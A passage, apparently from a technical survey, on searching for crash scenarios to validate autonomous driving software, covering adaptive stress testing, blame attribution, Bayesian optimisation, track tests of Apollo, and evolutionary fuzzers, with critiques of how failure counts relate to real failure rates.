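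A collision was easy to find from the second start because the pedestrian had to do little more than walk straight on. If the car begins 35 metres from the crossing, as in the 2020 description of the experiment, it arrives after 3.1 seconds at its initial speed. A pedestrian who walks straight on from 4 metres away reaches the middle of the lane after 2.9 seconds. The car doesn't react until the pedestrian is in the road, which leaves it little time to brake. This collision is the car's fault, and the researchers could identify a fix, which is to have the car watch for pedestrians beyond the kerb.

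### Collisions that teach nothing, and the same one again

In the other two cases the pedestrian was to blame. With one pedestrian starting at 2 metres, both algorithms sent the pedestrian into the road and then turned them towards the car. Koren and colleagues concede that a designer can't learn what to improve from such crashes. The crashes still counted as failures because they had defined a failure as any collision.

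Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, identify two faults in AST. It can find crashes that the vehicle did not cause, and it keeps finding the same failure. Both faults arise because the reward does not depend on who is to blame or on whether the crash is of a new kind. The first may well get worse as driving software improves, because other people will cause a larger share of the remaining crashes.

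To address the first fault, Corso and colleagues redefined failure using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that assigns blame for a collision. RSS calculates the smallest safe distance between two road users from their speeds, reaction time and braking. When they are too close both sideways and lengthwise, each must respond in a prescribed way, such as braking at a minimum rate. A car that fails to do so behaves improperly. With the chosen settings, which assume that the car reacts instantly, the smallest safe distance between a car travelling at 11.2 metres a second and a pedestrian crossing its path is about 9 metres. A reaction time of half a second would raise that distance to nearly 16 metres, so whether the car is to blame for a given crash depends on the parameters.

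A collision now counted as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen share of the episode. The researchers trained one network with the old reward and one with the new, and drew 1,000 episodes from each. The most common collisions under the old reward were not the car's fault, such as when a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. Under the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

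For the second fault, they added a bonus for novelty. Instead of 0, a collision earned an amount proportional to the average distance between its path and the paths of the failures already found. They tested this on two cars, one behind the other, with a pedestrian on each side of the crossing. A failure meant coming within half a metre of someone. Each search returned 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Original reward | With novelty bonus |
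|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 now pointed to possible weaknesses in the driving software, for the same number of search iterations. However, because the bonus favors unusual paths, the search no longer returns the most likely failure. With the RSS condition, the search covers a narrower set of failures but still looks for the most likely one within it.

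### Would a careful driver have avoided it?

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) judges blame by replaying the crash with a different driver. It keeps the other vehicle's movements fixed and replaces the tested car's speed control with a model of a careful and competent driver. The main model, from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. If the model also crashes, the collision is weak evidence that the tested car drove badly. If the model avoids the collision, the tested car should have avoided it too.

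The careful driver avoided 88.7% of the 408 collisions that their system generated from recorded urban traffic. For three other crash generators, the shares were 44.8%, 21.1% and 7.3%. A careful driver would also have crashed in more than nine out of ten of the last generator's collisions, which a count of crashes would not show. The share also depends on the reference driver. For their system, it was 79.7% under a Japanese model and 97.1% under RSS, and only 73.8% of the collisions were avoidable under all three driver models.

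The system rewards the other vehicle during training for closing in steadily and for hitting the tested car. It replays the crash with a careful driver only afterwards, so that driver has no effect on the reward. Unlike AST, the system doesn't add up log-probabilities, so it isn't meant to find the most likely crash. The careful driver can only brake, so the share of crashes found to be avoidable is an underestimate wherever steering would have helped. At roundabouts that share fell to 57.5%. The study included only vehicles, and Xiao and colleagues expect that pedestrians will need their own rules, so the method can't yet judge the crossing.

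A test that needs no replay takes less computation. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) use language models to write crash scenarios. They call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of room to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. By that test, 39.8% of their collisions were avoidable under one policy for the car's speed and 80.3% under another. They describe the measure as weak evidence, and it does seem to count too many collisions as avoidable. At 11 metres a second, a car needs about 11 metres to stop by their formula, and two seconds before impact it is about 22 metres away. If someone runs out half a second before the crash, the road was clear earlier in those two seconds, so the test labels the collision avoidable even though no driver could have foreseen it.

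### Why the likeliest path is not a failure rate

One reason given in the 2020 formulation for seeking the most likely failure is that its likelihood is an upper bound on that of every other failure. This limits each path separately but puts no useful limit on their total probability. In the three-step example, the most likely collision path has a probability of 0.0162, but the pedestrian can lunge at any of the three steps, and there are many other ways to advance two paces. Together, all the collision paths have a probability of 0.0766, nearly five times as much. With 100 steps and continuous movements, there are infinitely many such paths.

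When disturbances are continuous, p(x) is a density, so its value depends on the units. For the normal variable that fails above 5, the density at the most likely failure is 1.5×10⁻⁶, which is five times the failure probability. If the tester measures the same variable in units a thousand times smaller, the density falls to 1.5×10⁻⁹, but the failure probability doesn't change. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3×10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision and call it an unnormalised measure of likelihood. It can help to rank similar encounters, but it doesn't mean that the event happens once in 10¹⁷ flights.

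The most likely path also doesn't look like a typical drive. Under the crossing's base distribution, the single most likely episode has all 600 disturbances at zero. An ordinary episode, in which the disturbances vary as expected under the distribution, has a density lower by a factor of around e³⁰⁰. Yet practically all episodes are ordinary, because there are so many more of them. The most probable crash may likewise be a noise-free walk into the car's path, while most crashes would involve some noise at every step.

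The number of failures the search finds doesn't give a failure rate either. The aircraft search found near-collisions in 18% of its encounters. For a later version of ACAS X, plain sampling of nearly six million encounters from the same traffic model gave a near-collision probability of 1.7×10⁻⁴, about a thousand times lower. The search had 2,000 attempts at each encounter and used no importance weights. Feng and colleagues, discussed in a later section, also use reinforcement learning to provoke crashes but keep the importance weights.

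Even comparisons between two systems depend on how one counts. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the system it was to replace, and then for near-collisions that happened only with TCAS. They found 28 of the first kind and 39 of the second, and were reassured that this agreed with sampling studies that favour ACAS X. But the 28 came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so TCAS looks 39% worse if one counts near-collisions and more than twice as bad if one counts starting situations. When the search finds nothing, as in 82 of the first 100 encounters, the tester can't tell whether no failure was possible or the algorithm missed one.

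## From simulator to test track: falsification with Bayesian optimisation

At the pedestrian crossing, the search algorithm had up to 600 numbers to choose for each pedestrian. Many testers let the search choose only a few, such as when a pedestrian sets off and how fast they walk. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem. The tester looks for the scene x with the smallest robustness score ρ(x) and can stop as soon as a score is negative, which means failure.

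The simulator gives no formula for ρ, only a score for each scene the tester tries, and one try can take minutes. Bayesian optimisation spends a little extra computation on choosing each simulation well. It works in a loop:

1. Simulate a few scenes spread over the allowed ranges.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the scores, usually a Gaussian process. This model gives a predicted score for every untested scene and a standard deviation for the uncertainty of that prediction.
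3. Use an acquisition function, a rule that combines the prediction and the uncertainty, to choose the next scene.
4. Simulate that scene, add its score to the data, and return to step 2 until a failure turns up or the budget runs out.

### A hidden pedestrian in four simulations

Suppose a car reaches a crossing after 4 seconds without braking. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van starts 6 metres to the side of the car's centre line, sets off after a delay of 1 to 3 seconds, and walks at 1 to 2 metres a second. The tester sees only the score, which is the pedestrian's distance from the centre line when the car arrives, minus 1 metre (half the car's width).

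The tester starts with three of the four corners of the range. A delay of 1 second at a walking speed of 1 metre a second scores 2 metres. A delay of 3 seconds scores 4 metres at the same speed and 3 metres at double the speed. The fourth corner, a 1-second delay at the faster speed, is still untested.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores as normally distributed and correlated, with the correlation falling as scenes become less alike. Say that the tester assumes an average score of 3 metres, a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a correlation of exp(−½[(difference in delay / 2)² + (difference in speed)²]). Neighbouring corners then have a correlation of 0.61 and opposite corners 0.37. The prediction for the fourth corner works out as

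3 + 0.61 × (2 − 3) + 0.61 × (3 − 3) − 0.37 × (4 − 3) = 2.0 metres,

with a standard deviation of 2 × (1 − 0.37), or 1.3 metres. Shortening the delay had lowered the score by 2 metres and raising the speed had lowered it by 1, so a straight-line extrapolation would give 1 metre. The Gaussian process gives a higher figure because it pulls every prediction back towards the assumed average.

A rule that relies only on the model's predictions would choose the lowest one, 1.9 metres, at a delay of 1 second and a speed of about 1.5. That simulation would score 0.5, a near miss. A common alternative subtracts two standard deviations from the prediction, which favours scenes where the model is uncertain. This gives the fourth corner the lowest value in the whole range, −0.5. In the simulation of that corner, the pedestrian walks 6 metres in 3 seconds and is in the middle of the car's path when it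 arrives, so the score is −1, a collision.

Collisions occupy 4.4% of this range, so random sampling would take about 23 tries on average to find one. The search took four, partly because the collisions happened to lie in the only corner it had not yet tried.

Other acquisition functions strike this balance differently. Expected improvement scores a scene by how much it is likely to beat the best result so far, on average, while probability of improvement uses only the chance that it will. Thompson sampling draws one random function from the fitted Gaussian process and tests the scene where that function predicts the most danger.

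### Does it beat random search?

In *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues applied the loop to a low-speed automated vehicle and a pedestrian hidden by parked cars. They searched over the vehicle's speed and braking rate and the pedestrian's speed and angle. They contributed a way to look for more than one failure. After finding a minimum, the algorithm locates where the score climbs back to zero along each parameter, removes the box bounded by those points from the search range, and searches the rest.

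In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested their own motion planner on a simulated two-lane highway behind a slower vehicle, varying both speeds and the initial gap. To locate the failures, they first simulated a full grid of 1,331 scenes. The car left the road in 56 of them, and in another 52 the planner could not find a manoeuvre. They then ran Bayesian optimisation ten times in each of four configurations, with 15 starting simulations and a limit of 150. On average, the searches that succeeded found a first example of each failure in fewer than 100 simulations.

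They describe this as an order of magnitude better than the grid, but the grid is a weak baseline because it maps every failure, while their search only has to find one of each kind. Random search would be a fairer comparison. If each kind of failure is as common across the whole range as it is in the grid, random search would find both kinds after about 37 simulations on average. So "fewer than 100" does not show that their search beat random search.

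Some configurations did clearly worse. Using probability of improvement, with the car's sideways displacement as the score, five of the ten searches missed one kind of failure, whereas 150 random draws would miss one about once in 250 attempts. The score was partly to blame. When the planner found no manoeuvre, the simulation produced no trajectory and recorded the car's starting position, so a complete planner failure looked like an uneventful drive. Thompson sampling explored more widely and found both kinds of failure every time.

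### Apollo at a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested failures found in a simulator on a real car, a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road and walked on. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, so that they could run the same scene in the simulator and on the track.

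They wrote the scene in Scenic, a programming language whose programs define probability distributions over situations. Three parameters varied: the pedestrian's starting delay (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The centres of the car and pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart throughout. They generated the tests with VerifAI, a toolkit whose search methods range from random sampling to global optimisation. Here it drew the parameters at random from uniform distributions, with no surrogate guiding the search.

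The vehicle broke the requirement in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests, so about one random draw in fifty produced a failure and guided search was almost unnecessary. Track time was scarce, since eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day for about 25 runs. From random sampling, the researchers also learned which scenes were safe and which were unsafe. For the track, they chose two cases that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but lay close to failures in the parameter space, and two surrounded by other passes.

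| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Unsafe runs | Smallest distance on the track, by run (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed 1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2 | 2.06 to 6.19 |
| Failed 2 | 1.91 | 4 | 3 | 1.58 to 3.24 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 2 | 0 | 7.20 to 7.89 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 5 | 0 | 3.40 to 14.38 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1 | 1.94 to 6.36 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 3 | 0 | 2.79 to 8.50 |
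| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 2 | 0 | 6.36 to 9.00 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and in one of them the vehicle hit the pedestrian dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. A case that had failed in simulation was about nine times as likely to produce an unsafe run, so the simulator helped to choose tests. But the eight runs repeat only two scenes. Even if they were independent, a 95% interval for the share of simulated failures that recur on the track would run from about 24% to 91%.

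The simulated distance was a poor guide to the real one. In the marginal case that went wrong, the distance was 5.85 metres in simulation, larger than in one of the safe cases, but only 1.94 metres on the track. Identical settings also gave different runs. Part of the spread came from the equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. Part came from Apollo, which behaved differently even when the researchers repeated one simulation five times. A surrogate for such a system therefore has to allow for noise in each scene's score.

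The score also ranked a miss as more dangerous than a collision. The run that ended in a collision had a smallest distance of 2.06 metres, while another came to 1.58 metres without touching the dummy. The distance was measured between centres, and a car is much longer than it is wide, so its bumper can hit the dummy at a distance that would leave a gap beside the door.

The researchers replayed the track recordings and proposed a cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it switched back and forth between yielding and going ahead. A developer can use these findings, but they can't be used to estimate how often the car would hit someone.

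### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

The 2% depends on the ranges the researchers chose for the random draws, so it should not be read as a failure rate. If they had allowed delays of up to 23 seconds instead of 15 and found no failures among the longer delays, the share would have fallen to 1% for the same car.

In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, one of the four simulations (25%) ended in a collision, and collisions fill 4.4% of the allowed range. If walking speeds in ordinary traffic follow a normal distribution with mean 1.3 and standard deviation 0.2 metres a second, and all delays from 1 to 3 seconds are equally likely, the probability of a collision is about 0.2%, because few people walk fast enough to reach the car's path in time. Only this last number depends on the base distribution p, and it applies only when a hidden pedestrian is present.

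Importance weights can't correct the 25% figure, because the search always picks the scene that scores best under its acquisition function, so there is no proposal density q to divide by.

An empty search is hard to interpret too. If 1,294 random draws had produced no failure, the tester could say with 95% confidence that failures fill less than about 0.23% of the range. That small part of the range might still contain the scenes that drivers meet most often. Bayesian optimisation doesn't give even this bound, because it uses the scores of earlier scenes to choose each new one. Without the grid, the searches that missed one kind of planner failure would have looked complete to a tester. In the van example, no search limited to delays of 2 to 3 seconds would have found a collision, because none exists in that range.

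### Turning the surrogate into a probability

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues designed the method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* to produce a failure probability from the same loop. It needs only a record of pass or fail for each scene, and its surrogate predicts the probability that a scene fails. Each round chooses three scenes with three different rules:

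- Exploration picks a scene where the surrogate is very uncertain.
- Boundary refinement picks a scene near the line where the predicted probability of failure is one half.
- Failure sampling draws a scene at random from the predicted failures, in proportion to p.

Early on, the first two rules favour scenes that are likely under p. That preference fades with each round, so the search eventually covers the whole range.

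At the end, the tester evaluates the surrogate, not the simulator, on a fine grid and computes

estimate = Σ p(xᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ),

where g(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure at the grid point xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The surrogate is so cheap that the grid can have 250,000 points. How the search chose its scenes no longer matters directly, because it affects only how well the surrogate has learned where the failures are.

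The share of failures gives little information, as Moss and colleagues showed on an invented problem with two separate square failure regions. They gave different combinations of the three rules 90 evaluations each and compared the results with the known failure probability.

| Rules used | Share of evaluated scenes that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
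| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Failure sampling found the most failures, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by a fifth. Boundary refinement alone tends to stay in the first failure region it finds. Exploration alone rarely found a failure but was nearly as accurate as the full combination. With 999 evaluations on the same problem, the full method had an error below 1%, compared with 17% for the same surrogate using uniformly random scenes. Guided search therefore beat random search at estimating a probability in this two-dimensional problem.

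In the practical case, a neural network had to detect a runway in camera images from an approaching aircraft, and the search varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images (57%). The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so plain sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 images. The estimate settled after a little over 400 evaluations.

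The estimate depends on more assumptions than a weighted count of simulated crashes would. Most of the grid points were never simulated, so any failure region that the surrogate misses contributes nothing to the sum. Adding grid points doesn't reveal the error, and importance sampling's guarantee of an unbiased estimate doesn't cover it. Like any importance-sampling estimate, this one also depends on the base distribution, and Moss and colleagues say that recorded flight data would make theirs more realistic.

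The grid version also assumes that a scene either always fails or never does, which was not true of Apollo on the track. For systems with random behaviour, the method draws scenes from a distribution built on the acquisition functions, so that a density q exists, and applies importance weights to the observed results. The final sum then doesn't rely on the surrogate's predictions, but the problem of uneven weights returns.

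### More than a few parameters

A grid of 500 points per parameter has 250,000 points for two parameters and about 10¹⁶ for six. Other samplers can replace the grid, but the surrogate also predicts less well as parameters are added. With the correlation used in the van example, two scenes that differ by one unit of scale in every parameter have a correlation of 0.37 when there are two parameters, 0.05 when there are six, and 0.00005 when there are twenty. With many parameters, a simulation therefore gives almost no information about any scene except its close neighbours, and predictions elsewhere fall back to the assumed average. *AutoODD* (2025) describes how, as a result, the model often shows several equally promising directions, and the search can get stuck exploring one of them unless it has outside information about what the inputs mean.

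Awasthi and colleagues went from three parameters to six by adding the car's sideways starting position, wind gusts and road friction. Most searches stayed fast, and they call the result highly scalable, but the easier kind of failure now filled 31% of the grid, so random sampling would find it in about three draws on average. The other kind filled 3.6%, which would take about 28 random draws on average, and one search needed 472 simulations to find it. Alternating between sideways displacement and the planner's status as the score from one round to the next made the search for this second kind faster and more consistent.

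Faster simulation helps even in cases where guiding the search better does not. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) lets the algorithm choose at each step between a crude, fast simulator and an accurate, slow one. The algorithm found failures about as well as a search that used only the accurate simulator, with much less computation.

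More simulations also produce more copies of the same crash. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for generating failures in driving tests, filters out near-duplicates before counting. It describes each crash by the relative positions and speeds of the two vehicles over the last eight time steps and groups crashes with similar descriptions. Two cut-ins that differ slightly in sideways position can still count as separate failures, so the method adds a second comparison based on the sequence of events. The number of distinct failures depends on which comparison the tester uses.

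A count of distinct failures also doesn't show how many remain. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, instead reports coverage, the share of all dangerous scenes that a search finds. The test put Apollo behind a braking car, with four parameters and 60,480 possible scenes. A search without a surrogate, based on simulated annealing, found 84% of the safety-critical scenes, substantially more than random testing. Simulated annealing changes the current scene step by step and sometimes accepts a safer one to avoid getting stuck. However, the tester can calculate coverage exactly only if every dangerous scene in the range is already known.

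## Evolutionary search against complete driving software

The surrogate model behind Bayesian optimisation predicts poorly when a scenario has many parameters. Evolutionary search doesn't need a surrogate model. It simulates a population of scenarios, drops most of the safe ones and makes new scenarios by recombining and altering the rest. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used it to test Apollo 3.5, the version of Baidu's driving software that Fremont and colleagues tested on a track. A fuzzer is a program that feeds altered inputs to other software until it fails.

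### How the search breeds a scenario

AV-Fuzzer encodes a scenario as a list of manoeuvres for each background vehicle. A vehicle can follow its lane, change lane, or speed up or slow down to a target speed between 0 and 41 metres a second. Apollo drives from simulated sensor data, so its own behaviour is not in the list.

The robustness score is the safety potential, δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is the distance the car could travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. AV-Fuzzer measures δ four times a second and keeps the smallest value from the run.

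Suppose the car under test drives at 20 metres a second and brakes comfortably at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. Car A is 40 metres ahead in the same lane, and car B starts alongside in the left lane. Cars A and B each drive at one speed for the first 5 seconds, then switch instantly to another. The car under test overtakes a slow car if the left lane is free and otherwise brakes behind it. Its room to stop is the gap ahead plus the distance the car in front would cover while stopping.

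| Scenario | Car A (m/s) | Car B (m/s) | Response | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, parent 1 | 20, then 12 | 30 throughout | Overtakes A | 40 m |
| First generation, parent 2 | 20 throughout | 20 throughout | Follows A | 40 m |
| Second generation | 20, then 12 | 20 throughout | Brakes behind A | 8 m |
| Third generation | 20, then 4 | 20 throughout | Brakes behind A | −8 m |

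Neither parent scenario is dangerous. Crossover, which AV-Fuzzer applies with probability 0.4, swaps a background vehicle between two scenarios. The child gets car A from parent 1 and car B from parent 2, so A slows down while B blocks the left lane. The automated car has 40 + 18 = 58 metres of room and needs 50. Mutation then replaces one randomly chosen manoeuvre, with probability 0.3. In this case it lowers A's second speed to 4 metres a second, which cuts the room to 42 metres.

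Between generations, roulette selection draws the survivors at random, with probability proportional to their fitness. If fitness is 100 − δ, the second-generation scenario scores 92. Against three others that score 60, it has a 34% chance at each draw, compared with 25% if all four were equally likely. This preference is mild, so some weaker scenarios survive, and their manoeuvres may be useful in later combinations.

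When δ is −8 metres, the car can still stop in time by braking at 4.8 metres per second squared. AV-Fuzzer uses such near misses as seeds for a local search. It pauses the main search, fills a new population with copies of the seed, and mutates them at double the usual rate for five generations. If the main search stops improving on the average of its last five generations, AV-Fuzzer restarts it. To do so, it generates 1,000 random scenarios, calculates the background vehicles' paths without running the simulator, and keeps the scenarios whose paths differ most from those it has already tried.

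### Twenty hours with Apollo

Li and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer for ten hours on a simulated freeway and ten on a city road. One simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so they could run about 170 on each road. They counted a crash only if Apollo had failed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead or to yield to a vehicle with the right of way. For comparison, they ran random manoeuvres and adaptive stress testing for the same length of time.

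| Method | Freeway crashes, 10 hours | City crashes, 10 hours | Distinct types, 200 hours in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Random manoeuvres | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Part of the gain comes from the local search, which Li and colleagues found shortened the average time between crashes by a factor of about 1.8.

The five types of crash point to specific faults in Apollo. In the first, Apollo mistook two cars driving side by side for a single car in the next lane and hit the other one. In the second, it estimated that a car drifting into its lane was stationary when the car was moving at 4.56 metres a second. In the third, it planned a long curve around two slow cars and kept to it, between lanes, after one of them sped up. In the fourth, it rear-ended a car that had overtaken it and cut in, much as a Pony.ai test car did in a crash reported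 to the California authorities. In the fifth, the car ahead hit a stationary car, and Apollo began to brake 7.3 metres behind the car ahead when it needed 8.75 metres. Li and colleagues judged all five avoidable, but they relied on their own review and did not replay the crashes with a model of a careful driver.

AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes to random search's 1, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Its lead over adaptive stress testing, which found 5, is less certain. If the two methods were equally good and crashes were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten, and each method had only one run per road. Adaptive stress testing also looks for likely failures and tends to return to the same one, so a count of crash types doesn't measure how well it finds likely failures.

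Papers in this area often compare new search methods with few or weak baselines. *LawBreaker* (2022), which searches for violations of traffic laws, used random generation as its only baseline, with four runs of 420 tests for each method, because, according to the paper, no existing framework could evaluate traffic laws. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still used AV-Fuzzer and random testing as two of its three baselines. Random testing with the same budget is a useful minimum baseline, but beating it is a low bar for a new search method.

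### Several objectives, and a classifier to steer

A single score can miss part of the danger. In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tested a camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians in poor visibility. Each scenario specified the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position in two coordinates. The search minimised three scores at once: the distance between car and pedestrian, the pedestrian's distance from the most urgent warning zone, and the time to collision.

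When each scenario has several scores, the search compares scenarios by dominance. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on every score and more dangerous on at least one. A pass at 2 metres with 1.5 seconds to collision dominates a pass at 3 metres with 2 seconds. The first pass and a pass at 1 metre with 2.5 seconds do not dominate each other, because one leaves less time and the other is closer, so the search keeps both. The tester ends up with scenarios that are dangerous in different ways.

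Each simulation took about two minutes, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict the scores, with a margin of error. The search skipped the simulation for any scenario that would probably not be selected. They proved that the search still selects the same scenarios from a given set of candidates, as long as no true score is more dangerous than the most dangerous end of its predicted range. With a 95% margin, about one prediction in 40 breaks that condition. In a generation of 50 candidates with three scores each, that would be about four predictions, though few of them would affect the selection. The combined method beat random search and found potential errors that the company's manual tests had missed.

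The group then used a learned model to guide the breeding. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) trained decision trees to separate critical from harmless scenarios and bred new ones in the critical regions. This produced 78% more distinct critical scenarios than the evolutionary search without the trees. The group also looked for failures that arise when separate driving functions interfere with each other, for example when cruise control and emergency braking send conflicting speed commands, in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018).

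AutoFuzz, the method in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), trains a neural network classifier on completed simulations to predict which scenarios will end in a violation. The search uses these predictions to choose and adjust the next candidates. Depending on the scenario, AutoFuzz found on average 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the best competing method.

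### Fifty-nine crashes from five causes

Li and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer for another 180 hours and found 46 more crashes, all variants of the five types. They took this as a sign that the search was saturated. If the 46 crashes were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that unseen types make up less than about 6% of the crashes this search finds. But the local search deliberately generates close variants, so the crashes aren't independent and the true limit is higher.

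Even a firm limit would apply only to this search. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports a fuzzer that reproduced all five of AV-Fuzzer's crash scenarios and found 34 bugs. The paper argues from AV-Fuzzer's source code that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of them, because it alters only the paths of two nearby vehicles and counts only collisions between vehicles. A search can exhaust such a small space while the software still has many faults outside it.

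AutoFuzz instead counts a violation as new only if its inputs differ enough from those of earlier violations. A program can apply this rule automatically, but scenarios with different inputs may expose the same fault. Li and colleagues grouped AV-Fuzzer's crashes by cause, which tells a developer more but requires someone to study each crash. AutoFuzz's count of violations and AV-Fuzzer's five types are therefore not comparable, and a paper that reports only one kind of count can make a search look far more or less productive than it is.

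Repeating scenarios also wastes simulations. Zhou's search over crash-derived scenarios, described in the previous section, stores every scenario it tests and never runs it again. The genetic algorithm in that comparison replaces a repeated scenario with the nearest untested one.

### Crashes that a rerun may not reproduce

Fremont and colleagues saw Apollo behave differently in repeated runs of the same scenario. The AutoFuzz paper acknowledges that delays in the simulator can also cause failures unrelated to the driving software. For example, if the computer falls behind, Apollo may receive an image late and brake late.

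Evolutionary search makes this problem worse because it selects the lowest scores. Suppose 100 scenarios all have a true average gap of 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres between runs. If each is run once, the smallest measured gap will be about zero on average. The search would rank that scenario as the most dangerous and breed from it, although it is no more dangerous than the others.

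The remedy is to rerun each reported crash several times and give the share of runs that fail. Li and colleagues report no such reruns for their 59 crashes. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies and lists reproducibility among the limitations they discuss, along with the realism of scenarios and the behaviour of background vehicles.

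### Scenarios that traffic might actually produce

AV-Fuzzer can give a background vehicle any target speed up to 41 metres per second (148 kilometres per hour), even on a city road. Its rules for assigning blame cover whether Apollo drove badly, but not whether anyone would drive as the other cars did. DoppelTest, the third baseline in the 2025 comparison, runs several copies of the same driving software in one scene. Background vehicles controlled by this software should behave more sensibly than randomly steered ones, though not necessarily like people.

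Zhou instead took the ranges from recorded crashes. The study selected 143 crashes between two passenger cars from a Chinese database and reconstructed the cars' movements from video. Zhou built the scenarios around the most common type, the rear-end crash, with Apollo 7.0 driving the rear car. Crashes occurred in 4.4% of 11,000 random tests, 13.5% of the genetic algorithm's tests and 23.0% of those chosen by Zhou's simulated annealing.

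These ranges are realistic but narrow. Zhou removed outlying values, so the average deceleration of the car in front never exceeds about 1.85 metres per second squared, far less than in an emergency stop. Because the database contains human drivers' crashes, it may also lack scenes that confuse Apollo's perception but give people no trouble, such as two cars side by side.

Zhou reports that the annealing search found 97% of the crash scenarios, but the total includes only those that at least one of the four tested methods found. The random tests suggest that the whole range contains about 2,600 crash scenarios. Random testing's reported coverage of 25% implies that all four methods together found about 1,900 of them, but the annealing search's share of crashes implies that it alone found about 2,500. Because these two estimates conflict, the annealing search's true coverage could be as low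 as 70% or as high as 96%.

### What it would take to attach an exposure

Crashes found by evolutionary search have no importance weights, and as with Bayesian optimisation, the share of tests that crash is not a failure rate. Breeding is random, so a tester could in principle calculate the probability q of each possible child from the current population. But a child differs from its parents by little more than a swapped vehicle and a changed manoeuvre, so nearly every other scenario has zero probability at that step, which violates the support condition. The cross-entropy method avoids this problem because the distribution it fits still covers every episode.

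AV-Fuzzer also lacks the base probability p, because it has no model of how often drivers make each manoeuvre. AutoFuzz optionally accepts a probability distribution for each input field, which supplies part of p. Separate distributions don't capture correlations between fields, such as the larger gaps that drivers leave at higher speeds. Recorded crashes can't supply the rest of p, because they over-represent the situations that people handle badly.

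To estimate how often a crash would happen on real roads, the tester has to save the complete starting state and every later manoeuvre, then find out how often traffic produces something similar. For the slow car that drifts into Apollo's lane, the tester can start from the rate of closing cut-ins, which was one every 7.64 miles in the Michigan recordings. Exact speeds and gaps never recur, so the tester sets a range around those in the crash and uses recorded driving to estimate what fraction of cut-ins fall inside it. The tester then samples scenarios from that range in proportion to how often they occur in traffic and simulates each one, more than once if the outcome varies. If 1 in 100,000 cut-ins falls inside the range and 30% of the runs end in a crash, this kind of crash happens about once every 2.5 million miles. Adding up the rates for every range the search found would still leave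 out the crashes it missed.

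## Simulating a complete driving system: highway traffic and OpenPilot

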